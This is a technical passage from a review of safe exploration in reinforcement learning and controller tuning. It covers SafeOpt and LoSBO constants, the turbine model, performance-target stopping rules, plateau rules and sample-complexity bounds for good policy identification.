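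Each trial on a real plant also takes time and causes wear, so Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, advise running as few trials as possible. Wear could also undermine the coverage already achieved. Once SafeMDP certifies a state as safe, it never withdraws that certificate, which is reasonable only if the machine still behaves as it did when the explorer took its measurements.

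### How caution shrinks the explored area

Even with unlimited time, an explorer can run out of permitted actions before it reaches the true limit of the safe area. In Hans and colleagues' method, how early this happens depends on how well the backup policy recovers.

BurnSim's formulas show that a one-step delay in the backup policy can force the system to refuse an action that a better controller would make safe. If the system adds fuel at 0.80 on the path described earlier, the ready-made controller keeps the lowest reward at −0.23, so the action is allowed. If the backup policy instead holds the fuel at 0.85 for one step before cutting it, the humming peaks at 9.6 rather than 5.7 and the lowest reward is −2.62. This is below τ = −1, so the system must refuse the action.

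The backup policy that Hans and colleagues learned from a teacher had a similar weakness. The learned policy could choose only actions the teacher had tried, and in many states the teacher had tried only one. It copied poor choices along with good ones, which explains why it reduced the humming so slowly.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, directly measured the drawbacks of caution. In their simulation, a cart learns to reach chosen positions on a track while balancing a pole. A safety policy trained beforehand can take over from the learner. The program uses the worst 10% of forecasts to estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a calm state, and switches between the two policies when this number crosses a threshold.

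With the threshold at 30 steps, no run had any mistakes, but the cart reached very few of its goals. A threshold of 70 improved coverage but led to far too many mistakes. In the best compromise, the safety policy took over above 70 steps and returned control below 30. The cart then reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a learner without a safety policy, and the worst run still had 27 mistakes. Some of the goals it missed were so close to the end of the track that the safety policy kept the cart away from them.

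The same arrangement was less stable on a simulated drone, where equal thresholds were safer. Engineers would therefore have to choose thresholds separately for each machine, which is awkward if they must avoid mistakes while finding out which ones work.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues found the same trade-off with a simulated vehicle in a square area where random disturbances were strongest around one point. Each control had to keep the vehicle inside the area and bring it back near the start, each with probability at least 1 − ε. After 1,000 rounds, they compared the predicted safety of 1,000 controls with the true values.

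| Permitted failure probability ε | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

These errors are very large for a probability, since guessing 0.5 for every control would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The estimator returns values near 0 where it has no nearby data, so much of the error probably comes from safe controls that the explorer never tried.

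Exploration slows most where controls are only just safe enough. If the limit is 0.90, a control with a true safety probability of 0.95 exceeds it by 0.05, while one with 0.91 exceeds it by only 0.01. Because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, certifying the second control takes at least 25 times as many trials. Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe such regions as bottlenecks that can stop exploration. Safe controls beyond the bottleneck then remain unexplored.

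### Constants that engineers do not know

An explorer could be less cautious if engineers knew exactly how the machine might behave between readings. The proofs of complete exploration assume that engineers know at least some limits on this behavior. For SafeOpt, one limit is an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, the norm increases with the function's height and how sharply it bends, and the kernel determines how these are measured.

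B directly affects the width of the confidence intervals:

half-width = (B + noise term) · σ

With σ = 0.1, the half-width of the confidence interval is at least 1 for B = 10 and at least 2 for B = 20, even without counting the noise. Too large a B may leave the explorer unable to certify anything new as safe, but setting it too low may make the intervals miss the true value and let the explorer enter an unsafe state.

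Fiedler and colleagues tested both errors on 100 artificial functions whose true norm was 10. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run. They also tested a common shortcut that sets the half-width to two standard deviations without using B.

| Setting | Runs where exploration never started | Runs with a safety violation | Same, for the worst function |
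|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the correct B, exploration failed to start in three out of ten runs. With B doubled, it failed to start in more than two out of three. Exploration started far more often with the shortcut, but on one function the shortcut broke the safety limit in over a quarter of the runs. The rover on the Mars map used even narrower intervals, of 1.4 standard deviations, so its good coverage does not show what the method would achieve with its guarantee intact.

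Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider a known bound on the norm a reasonable minimum assumption. Engineers who do not have one can choose a high value, which is safe but slows exploration. Fiedler and colleagues answer that too high a value can leave the algorithm "getting stuck". They add that nobody can say what counts as high, because no one knows how to derive the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their experiment supports the first point, at least when the number of trials is small.

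Later work has not solved this problem. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm, while *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates it from data. But an estimate from a few safe readings could miss sharp changes elsewhere, which the bound has to allow for.

Fiedler and colleagues propose to do without the norm. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading *y* at one setting, it certifies every setting at distance *d* for which

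y − E − L · d ≥ τ

In the same tests, LoSBO had no safety violations and failed to start in 0.018% of runs. It is guaranteed to be safe if L and E are correct, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

Choosing the noise limit E also involves a compromise. A safe setting close to the threshold can give a reading below it by chance, and the operator may then shut down the machine unnecessarily. To prevent these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true limit, but a larger E reduces the area that each reading certifies. If τ = 0, L = 1 and the reading is 0.05, raising E from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the certified distance from 0.04 to 0.03.

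LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee on exploration. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it may explore poorly in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen. They calculated L from the true function, which an engineer would not know, and added a 10% margin. Estimating L on the machine would require trials that are safe before L is known. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls finding an upper bound on L "not trivial" in practice. In Yang and colleagues' double integrator example, an L about 16% too high left 99% of the available zone unexplored.

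### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a more general argument against exploring everything. They consider an agent that acts forever without a reset, where an agent is any system that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. The agent must be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected future reward must approach the best still possible from its current situation. This must hold in every computable environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any accuracy.

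They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to try some course of action but stops trying it after a finite number of attempts.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
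3. An agent that never makes this attempt would stay far below the optimum in that environment. It would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least *p* each time, its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

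The agent can escape destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself. They prove that the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that need to approach the optimum only on average over time.

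One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he might have missed a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test whether it could fly.

The result does not apply to the explorers described so far, because they do not have to consider every computable environment. SafeMDP assumes that the safety measure is smooth, which rules out a heaven that can be reached only through one more fatal attempt. It starts from a safe seed, enters only states it can certify as safe and return from, and stops after a finite number of readings. Hans and colleagues' system similarly uses a backup policy to return from unfamiliar states. For these explorers, full coverage means trying everything inside the safely explorable area, so they can leave actions outside it untested.

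Their safety then depends on those assumptions and on the quality of the forecasts. If a system tries 10,000 new actions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of damage, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. SafeMDP limits the failure probability for the whole run to δ, as long as its assumptions hold. Hans and colleagues' safety function has no such limit.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Like a safe seed, the mentor supplies knowledge about safety that the agent does not have to discover itself. The drawback is that the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best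 possible behaviour.

They also show that it can be rational to stop exploring while a question is still open. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or stays at 0 forever. Trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But after a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would be worth at most about 0.455, so an agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the first action and may never learn whether the second would have given a reward.

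### Cheaper estimators and simulators

Some of these obstacles have become smaller. A standard Gaussian process fitted to 52,000 readings would need a table of 2.7 billion pairwise similarities. Murali and colleagues avoid this table by keeping running totals. They report finding nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation. The gain in safe states seems to come from the comparison in which they count more safe states than the grid has squares, so the saving in computing time is the more reliable result.

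In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the same idea on a simulated robot arm with two parameters to tune. Their method's safe set was larger than SafeOpt's after the first trial and had stopped growing by trial 60. They conclude that their method explores the safe set significantly faster, with comparable safety guarantees.

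Faster estimators reduce the computing time per trial, but the machine still has to carry out the trials. Murali and colleagues' method also requires a known L. The method removes one reason for stopping early but does not affect the growth in the number of states.

Simulators can take over some of the trials, because wear does not matter in a simulation and the system can restart freely from any state. Baumann and colleagues point out that a simulator is too inaccurate to find the best controller for a real robot but may still provide a safe seed. A larger seed would leave less to explore on the machine itself. However, exploring a simulator fully does not amount to covering the machine, and errors in preparation can carry over into later exploration. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart for 2 million simulated steps each, varying only the random starting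 point of the training. One policy led to no mistakes in three later exploration runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

Researchers still often complain that safe exploration is hard to scale. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) says that many methods that guarantee safety throughout learning, including SafeMDP, are computationally hard to extend to problems with many dimensions. Some methods can handle more dimensions, but they no longer try to cover the whole space. Fiedler and colleagues' variant of LoSBO needs no grid. Instead of searching for expanders, it looks within the certified area for the setting with the highest optimistic estimate of performance. LineBO has handled up to 40 parameters by searching along one line at a time, which leaves almost all of the space unexplored.

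## How does a performance target end exploration?

To use a performance target, the engineers choose a number μ0, the average reward they want from the machine. Exploration then follows a loop:

1. The system explores for a while within its safety limits and adds the new transitions to its data.
2. A learning algorithm computes the best policy it can find from all the data so far.
3. The engineers estimate the average reward that this policy would earn.
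4. If the estimate reaches μ0, exploration ends and the machine can run the policy. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1.

The target reduces the risk only by ending exploration earlier, not by making any single trial safer. The safety function or the pessimistic safe set still limits what the system may try in step 1.

For step 3, the engineers can calculate the policy's reward from the recorded data, which needs no further trials but is unreliable where the data are sparse. They can also run the policy on the machine and measure the reward, but each test is another trial and the policy must be safe to run. The engineers must also decide how often to check. Checking after every 100 trials may mean running up to 99 more than needed, but if they check after every trial, the algorithm has to learn a new policy each time.

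Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, turn the loop into an algorithm whose final answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. During exploration, the algorithm computes lower and upper confidence bounds on the reward of the most promising policy. The policy becomes a candidate when its lower bound exceeds μ0 by a margin, which shrinks as the two bounds approach each other. The algorithm then runs the candidate repeatedly and computes a second lower bound from these runs alone. If that bound also reaches μ0, the algorithm stops and returns the policy. If the bound does not reach μ0 within a set number of runs, exploration resumes with a budget more than twice as large. Their setting has no safety limit, so a real machine would need one added.

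### Three targets for the gas turbine

In BurnSim, the turbine model, the choice of μ0 strongly affects the amount of exploration. The published formulas are enough to calculate how much exploration three different targets would have led to.

| Target μ0 | A policy that meets it | When exploration could end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | hold the fuel at 0.50 | after a few exploratory actions |
| 1.16 | sweep the fuel between 0.25 and 0.80 | once the data cover high fuel and humming of about 2 |
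| 1.20 | none | only at full coverage |

Exploration starts from the ready-made controller, whose two fuel levels, 0.40 and 0.45, earn 0.64 and 0.81 when the humming is at its minimum, an average of 0.725. Adding fuel at 0.45 brings the turbine to a fuel level of 0.50 and humming of 0.10. Keeping the fuel at 0.50 then leaves both values unchanged and earns a reward of 4 × 0.5² = 1.0 at every step, with no penalty. An explorer that proceeds level by level would try adding the fuel on level 0 and keeping it constant on level 1, so a target of 1.0 could end exploration almost at once.

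Hans and colleagues give 1.166 as the average reward of the best policy. A simple 22-step cycle that raises the fuel from 0.25 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05 and then lowers it again achieves the same average. Because the reward for power grows with the square of the fuel, the turbine gains more in the high half of the cycle than it loses in the low half. The humming lags behind the fuel. It is only 0.58 when the fuel peaks, reaches 2.08 when the fuel is back at 0.55, and dies down before the next climb.

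With a target of 1.16, the system has to learn about these states, because a similar cycle that goes no higher than 0.75 and stays there for three steps averages only 1.157. Raising μ0 from 1.0 to 1.16 therefore turns a very short exploration into one that has to cover much of the difficult part of the state space.

The system cannot reach a target of 1.2, so without another stopping rule it would keep exploring until full coverage, about 52,000 steps later.

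A careless test could still suggest that a policy had met the target. A policy that adds fuel at every step, starting from zero, earns an average of 1.27 over the first 19 steps, but by then damage is unavoidable. The engineers would discover that the policy wrecks the turbine only if they ran the test for longer or checked the policy with the safety function.

### Where does the target come from?

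The obvious starting point for a target is what the existing controller earns, which is 0.725 on the turbine. The controller already meets a target of 0.725, so exploration would end before it began. The engineers would have to add the improvement that they think is worth the trials. A target of 1.0 is 38% more than the controller earns, and the best possible policy earns 61% more than the controller.

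Li and Cheung give examples of performance targets from other fields. Doctors compare a new treatment with the standard of care, whose results they already know. A cloud computing provider promises its customers a certain level of reliability in a service level agreement, and a routing policy that meets that level is good enough. Institutional investors often require a trading strategy to beat a benchmark based on an index with a long history.

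In all these cases, the threshold comes from outside the learning problem, so nobody has to know how good the best policy is. This distinguishes a target from the more common aim of finding a policy within some distance ε of the best. Li and Cheung point out that engineers cannot choose an ε that guarantees a reward of μ0 unless they know the best reward. On the turbine, any ε up to 0.166 would guarantee a reward of 1.0, but an engineer could calculate that limit only after finding the best policy.

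A target based on an existing controller's performance is useful only if the learned policy's results are comparable. If the controller's average was measured in winter and the engineers test the learned policy in summer, the difference may be due to the weather. Running both policies under the same conditions gives a more reliable comparison but requires more trials.

Some researchers choose the target by experiment. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PATH, a method that trains a system on a network of practice tasks. PATH ends practice on a task early if the reward reaches a threshold, which is 150 by default. The researchers compared this with thresholds of 100 and 200 and with no threshold. Without a threshold, the system practised each task exactly 20 times, used much of its training on tasks it had already mastered, and covered less of the network.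 A target for each task can therefore increase overall coverage by freeing trials for tasks the system has not yet learned.

### A robot that stops when its grasps are good enough

*LEGS* (Fu, Danielczuk and colleagues, 2021) gives a robot a performance target for picking up awkward objects. The work is mainly about efficiency rather than safety, since a failed grasp usually just leaves the object in place or tips it over.

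An object can come to rest in several poses, and each pose needs its own grasp. For every pose, the program samples 2,000 possible grasps and works with 100 of them at a time. It starts from the success rates predicted by a general grasping network and updates them after each attempt. To choose the next grasp, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each one and picks the grasp with the highest rate. After a successful grasp, the robot turns the object in a random direction and drops it, so that it may land in a new pose. Every 100 grasps, the program replaces those that are very likely to be worse than the best one or to succeed less than 20% of the time.

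The target applies to the success rate over all poses, weighted by how often the object lands in each. The robot doesn't know these landing probabilities, or even how many poses there are. The program therefore computes a lower bound as follows:

1. For each pose seen so far, it takes the estimated success rate of the best grasp.
2. It draws a set of landing probabilities that fits the landings observed, with some probability reserved for poses the robot has not seen.
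3. It calculates the overall success rate, on the assumption that the robot always fails in an unseen pose.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a total of 3,000 times and takes the value that 95% of the results exceed.

The robot stops when this value reaches the minimum the user has set. Suppose that the object has landed in the same pose every time and that the best grasp there has an estimated success rate of 90%. After *n* landings, the lower bound is

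0.9 × 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

This gives 78% after 20 landings and 87% after 100. If the target is 85%, the robot needs 52 landings before it may stop, even if its estimate for the grasp never changes. It needs the extra landings to make sure it has not overlooked a common pose.

Fu and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on 14 difficult objects, checking it every 100 grasps up to a limit of 3,000. The bound was below the true success rate 95.8% of the time, close to the intended 95%, and the two differed by 2.97% on average. Across a range of targets, the robot stopped well before the limit on average, and higher targets took longer. A user can therefore move on from an easy object and spend the time on one the robot cannot yet grasp.

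The bound allows for uncertainty about the landings, but step 1 uses a single estimate for each grasp, with no allowance for error. When the program picks the best of 100 grasps, it may pick one that has done well by luck. The pessimistic assumption about unseen poses probably offsets some of this error, at least early on.

### Five good test episodes

An explorer's own results are a poor guide to how well its learned policy would do, because some of its actions serve only to gather information. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) keep the two purposes apart. Their program learns one value Q for the reward that an action should bring and another value U for the exploration it should bring. The system takes the action with the highest

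Q + κ · U

Setting κ to zero stops exploration immediately and leaves a policy that optimizes only for reward. The usual method instead adds an exploration bonus to the reward, so the learned values mix the two. After the bonus ends, the policy may still steer towards places that used to earn it.

Morere and Ramos tested a performance target with a simulated taxi, which has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a 5 × 5 grid with some walls. The taxi receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and −0.1 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. After each learning episode, the program ran five test episodes without exploration. If the return was above 0.1 in all five, exploration ended permanently.

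| Method | Runs that reached the target | Episodes needed | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 9 in 10 | 111 | 0.08 |
| Bonus added to the reward | 9 in 10 | 242 | −33.26 |
| Occasional random actions | none | – | – |

Separate values more than halved the number of episodes. The returns in the last column are more worrying. With the added bonus, policies that had just passed five tests then averaged −33.26, equivalent to more than 300 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs per episode. Even with separate values, the average return after the tests was slightly below the target of 0.1.

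Five good episodes are weak evidence, because a policy that succeeds in four episodes out of five passes the test about one time in three, and testing after every learning episode gives it many chances to pass. Testing also takes more episodes than learning. If the 111 episodes in the table are learning episodes only, the program also ran about 555 test episodes. The extra episodes are harmless in a simulated taxi, but on a real turbine each test would add wear and risk.

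### When the policy stops improving

Engineers without a target can use a plateau rule, like the one in Hans and colleagues' patent application, and stop exploring when the policy no longer improves. They only need to compare recent results with earlier ones.

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, combine the plateau rule with a performance target. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, and used the rule to decide when to switch to the next behaviour. Their research concerns the structure of the robot's neural network, and safety plays no part in it. The program compares the latest 50,000 episodes with the 50,000 before them and switches if three conditions hold:

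- The average return of the latest episodes is at least 500.
- It differs from the earlier average by at most 5%.
- The difference is no larger than one standard deviation of the returns.

The program does not check for a plateau during the first 250 million steps, and it switches after 1.5 billion steps whatever the results. These step counts are manageable because 8,192 simulated robots train at once. A single machine taking one step per second would need about eight years for the first 250 million.

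The minimum return prevents the program from stopping at a plateau where the robot has learned nothing useful. But it offers no protection against a plateau above the minimum. The turbine gives an example. Suppose that the learner first holds the fuel at 0.50 and then, as the data grow, sweeps over a wider and wider range. The formulas give these averages:

| Fuel range | Average reward | Improvement |
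|---|---|---|
| held at 0.50 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.015 | 1.0% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.031 | 1.6% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.054 | 2.2% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.079 | 2.4% |
| 0.25 to 0.80 | 1.166 | 8.1% |

A rule that stops exploration when the improvement is 5% or less would stop at the second row, where a minimum of 1.0 is already met, and miss the largest gain, which comes at the end. A real learner might not follow this path, but small steps away from a decent policy often bring small gains, and the plateau rule provides no way to check whether a larger one lies beyond them.

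Much longer plateaus occur in practice. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for a type of puzzle that it initially could not solve, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. They first rewarded programs that passed some of the tests, then only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. A plateau rule that looked back over 100 or 200 steps would have ended the run before this rise, while a modest target, such as 10%, would have kept it going.

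A theorem in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same pattern for training on tasks of mixed length. Under its assumptions, the model masters short tasks first, then gets almost no reward on the next length for a long time before improving rapidly. During this period, the reward on the longer tasks comes mostly from lucky guesses, which provide little information about how to solve them. Meanwhile, practice on the shorter tasks continues to improve the skills needed for the longer ones, even though the rewards for the shorter tasks have stopped rising.

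Waiting longer before stopping reduces this risk, but it is hard to know how long to wait. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), an intermediate plateau can last 100 to 1,000 times as long as the first phase of learning. If a machine learned quickly for 50 trials and then stopped improving, the next gain might take another 5,000 to 50,000 trials, which few engineers would run on real equipment.

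*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, makes a good argument for stopping, however. It holds that a plateau at a sensible accuracy usually means success, because the run has brought out nearly all the ability the model already had, and that continuing mostly wastes budget. The guide distinguishes such a saturated run from a stalled one by looking at groups of attempts at the same problem. In a saturated run, the attempts in a group still get different results and the average is close to its ceiling. In a stalled run, all the attempts in a group get the same result from early on, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

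This check would have been useful in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle, so at a success rate of 1%, about 85% of these groups of attempts would contain only failures. The check could have shown that the run was not saturated, but not that a breakthrough was coming. A safe explorer on a real machine needs a different check, because its results can also level off when the safety function stops it from reaching better states.

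### A target is not a floor

Engineers may also set a minimum reward during exploration. In a workshop paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel use such a minimum as one of three possible definitions of safety. Their example is a chemical plant that tries new process settings to reduce costs. The plant has to stay in production, so its expected revenue must cover its expenses throughout the experiments.

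A floor limits which policies the system may use to explore, but not how long it explores. The plant could experiment for years as long as it covered its costs. A performance target ends exploration once the system finds a policy that meets it, but doesn't limit losses before then. With a target of 1.16 and no floor, a turbine could earn very little for thousands of steps before exploration ended.

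If no policy can satisfy the floor, Moldovan and Abbeel's system stops exploring and optimizes only for safety. Exploration may then stop because the floor is too high, even though the system has not found a good policy.

The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to each step or to an average. The existing turbine controller averages 0.725, but it would violate a per-step floor of 0.725 because every second step earns 0.64. The best policy would violate it too, since it earns about 0.25 when the fuel is at its lowest. Moldovan and Abbeel's floor applies to the expected total reward, so a policy can make up for poor steps with good ones, whereas the safety threshold τ applies to each reward separately.

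Engineers who tune controllers sometimes use the same performance measure as both the goal and the safety limit. Fiedler and colleagues consider this case, in which the program searches for the best-performing settings but may only try those that perform above a minimum. If the engineers also wanted a performance target, they would have to set it above this minimum. The safe settings they start from already meet the minimum, so a target equal to it would end exploration before the first trial.

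## What does a performance target save, and what if it cannot be met?

How much exploration a performance target saves depends on whether any policy can meet it, which nobody knows beforehand. The system can stop once it finds a policy that meets the target, but if none exists, it has to rule out every policy to establish that.

Li and Cheung call this problem good policy identification. In their version, the system works in episodes of H steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It knows the rewards in advance, but not how likely each action is to lead to each next state. V* stands for the expected total reward of the best policy in one episode. The target μ0 is also a total here, so with H = 10 a target of 6 means an average of 0.6 per step. The correct answer depends on V*:

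- If V* is above μ0, the system has to return a policy worth at least μ0.
- If V* is below μ0, it has to report that no such policy exists.

The answer may be wrong with probability at most δ, and the system should need as few episodes as possible on average.

### One setting out of a hundred

The difference between the two cases is easiest to see on a machine with a single state, where choosing a policy just means choosing a setting. Suppose that there are 100 settings, that results vary around each setting's true average with a standard deviation of 1, and that δ = 0.05. Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, prove how many trials any reliable method needs on average when δ is small:

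- If some settings meet the target, the minimum is 2 · log(1/δ) / d², where d is the amount by which the best setting exceeds the target.
- If none does, the minimum is the sum of 2 · log(1/δ) / d² over all settings, where d is the amount by which each one falls short.

If the best setting exceeds the target by 0.5, this gives about 24 trials. If all 100 settings fall short by 0.5, it gives about 2,400, because the system must test them all.

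The 24 trials only confirm a good setting, and the system has to find it first. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) gives bounds that include this search. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 103 trials for the search if one setting exceeds the target by 0.5 and the other 99 fall short by 0.5. If ten settings exceed it, the formula gives about 13. Lowering the target can therefore save trials both by widening the best setting's margin over it and by letting more settings meet it.

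An engineer could instead treat the target as a 101st setting with a known result and look for the best of all 101, but this wastes trials. If two settings yield 1.20 and 1.19 and the target is 1.00, finding the better one takes at least (0.20/0.01)² = 400 times as many trials as confirming that the first meets the target.

When several settings look good enough, the system should pick one and stay with it. *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (Degenne and Koolen, 2019) shows that if two settings are equally good, dividing the trials evenly between them doubles the number needed, because results for one setting do not help confirm the other.

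### How BEE-GPI works

With more states, the system can't test every policy separately. A policy chooses an action for every state at every step, so even a machine with 4 states, 2 actions and 8 steps has 2³² policies, or about 4.3 billion. Li and Cheung's algorithm, BEE-GPI, learns how the machine behaves and works out promising policies from that. It proceeds in phases, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

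1. *Optimistic exploration.* For each action in each state, the program keeps a range of probabilities that fit the data. It computes the policy that would earn most if the most favourable probabilities in these ranges were true. The system runs this policy for one episode and adds the transitions to its data. Either the policy turns out to be good or the new data make the program less optimistic about it.
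2. *Early stopping.* After each episode, the program checks whether the lower bound on its current policy is high enough to make the policy a candidate. It also computes an upper bound on V*, and if this is below μ0, the provisional answer is that no policy meets the target. If neither happens before the phase's budget runs out, the next phase begins.
3. *Verification.* BEE-GPI returns the candidate only if fresh runs confirm it. Otherwise the next phase begins.

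The program can use a low confidence level when it searches for candidates. In phase k, it allows an error probability of 1/3ᵏ during exploration, which is 33% in the first phase and 11% in the second. A bad candidate wastes some runs, but verification uses the full confidence level and will almost certainly reject it.

A report that no policy is good enough has no such safeguard, because there is no single policy to run as a check. BEE-GPI therefore accepts this report only once 1/3ᵏ is below δ/10. With δ = 0.05, it waits until phase 5, where 1/3⁵ is about 0.4%. All phases share the exploration data, so the system does not start over in each phase.

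The verification step explains why part of the cost does not depend on the size of the machine. An episode earns between 0 and H in total, so the average of N runs is usually within about H · √(log(1/δ)/N) of the policy's true value. If the policy exceeds the target by d, the system needs roughly

N = H² · log(1/δ) / d²

runs to confirm it. The formula contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions, because only the total reward of each run matters.

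Other verification methods use the individual transitions. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that considers models in which the policy would fall on the other side of the target, looks for the one closest to the data, and stops when the data rule it out. This search is difficult. In one example, a policy exceeds the target under two models of a three-state machine but misses it under the model halfway between them. The method also assumes that the system can try any action in any state at will, which a safe explorer can't do on a real machine.

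### How many episodes an attainable target takes

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and d the gap between V* and μ0. Li and Cheung prove that if the target is attainable, BEE-GPI needs on average at most about

H² · log(1/δ) / d² + H⁴ · S² · A / d²

episodes, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of verification, and the second is mainly the cost of finding a candidate. Only the first grows as the engineers demand more confidence. The table shows its value for H = 10 and δ = 0.05.

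| Gap over the episode | Gap per step | First term, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3 million |

The gap affects this term far more than the confidence level does. Making an error fifty times less likely, with δ = 0.001, would only raise it from 300 episodes to about 690. The turbine model's best average reward is 1.166, so raising the target from 1.00 to 1.16 would multiply the term by about 765 if the turbine behaved randomly.

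The real numbers are higher than these. If a candidate exceeds the target by 1, BEE-GPI's formula requires about 1,000 verification runs in the first phase, partly because it allows for repeated checks. The proof also guarantees only that a candidate exceeds the target by about 1% of the gap between V* and μ0. Verifying a candidate that close to the target would take about 10,000 times as many runs as verifying the best policy. Optimistic exploration will often find a better one, but the theory does not guarantee it.

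The second term is also much larger than the first on most machines. With H = 10, 20 states, 3 actions and a gap of 1, it comes to 12 million. Some of this may be slack in the proof, but Li and Cheung show that no algorithm can avoid the search altogether. On the hardest problems, the minimum is about

H · log(1/δ) / d² + H² · S · A / d²

In one example, a machine moves to a random state at every other step, whatever the system does. In each state, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a reward. To meet the target, the system has to find the right action in many of the states, and finding it in one gives no information about the others. With about 100 states, 100 actions, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the search term is about 33,000 times the verification term. A performance target makes it easy to confirm a policy, but finding the policy can still require a lot of exploration.

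### Compared with finding the best policy

Most earlier research of this kind aims instead for best policy identification, which means finding a policy within ε of the best, again with an error probability of at most δ. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) presents one such algorithm, BPI-UCRL, which explores optimistically. BEE-GPI takes its exploration method from BPI-UCRL, but BPI-UCRL stops only when the upper bound on V* and the lower bound on its own policy's value are at most ε apart. Suppose these bounds are 6.5 and 5.2. With a target of 5, BEE-GPI already has a candidate, whereas BPI-UCRL with ε = 0.5 has to keep exploring.

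Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that on the hardest problems, any algorithm for finding a near-optimal policy needs on the order of

H³ · S · A · log(1/δ) / ε²

episodes. In their example, a single action, taken in one particular state at one particular step, slightly raises the chance of a reward, and the system has to find it among roughly H · S · A possibilities. Here the numbers of states and actions multiply the confidence term. For the machine with 20 states and 3 actions, with H = 10 and ε = 1, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 138,000 episodes. For an attainable target with a gap of 1, it adds 230 to BEE-GPI's bound.

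This comparison leaves out BEE-GPI's second term. At δ = 0.05, the formula for a near-optimal policy gives about 180,000 episodes in total, while BEE-GPI's bound is 12 million. Domingues and colleagues name an existing algorithm that matches the first formula. If we ignore constants in the formulas, BEE-GPI's total is lower only when log(1/δ) exceeds H · S = 200, which means a δ below 10⁻⁸⁷. The bounds alone therefore do not prove that a target saves episodes at ordinary confidence levels.

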